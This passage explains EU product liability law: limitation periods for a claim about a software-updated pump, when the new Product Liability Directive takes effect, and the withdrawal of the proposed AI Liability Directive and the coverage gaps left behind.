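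She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires in March 2037, ten years after the pump went on the market. An ordinary update does not restart that period, but if this one had changed the pump so substantially that it counted as a new product, the ten years would run from June 2029.

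### How things stand

The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Romania and the other member states have until that date to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, so courts may have to deal with its uncertain treatment of software for another ten years or so.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, failed. The Commission had presented it on the same day in 2022 to cover claims based on fault, such as negligence by a company using an AI system. It would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The legal affairs committee led Parliament's work on it, with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss as rapporteur.

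The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In May 2025 IMCO, of which Botoş was no longer a member, called the law premature and unnecessary and urged the lead committee to seek its rejection. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

The Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim under it. Someone unfairly refused a loan by an AI system, for example, still has to rely on other EU laws or national liability rules.
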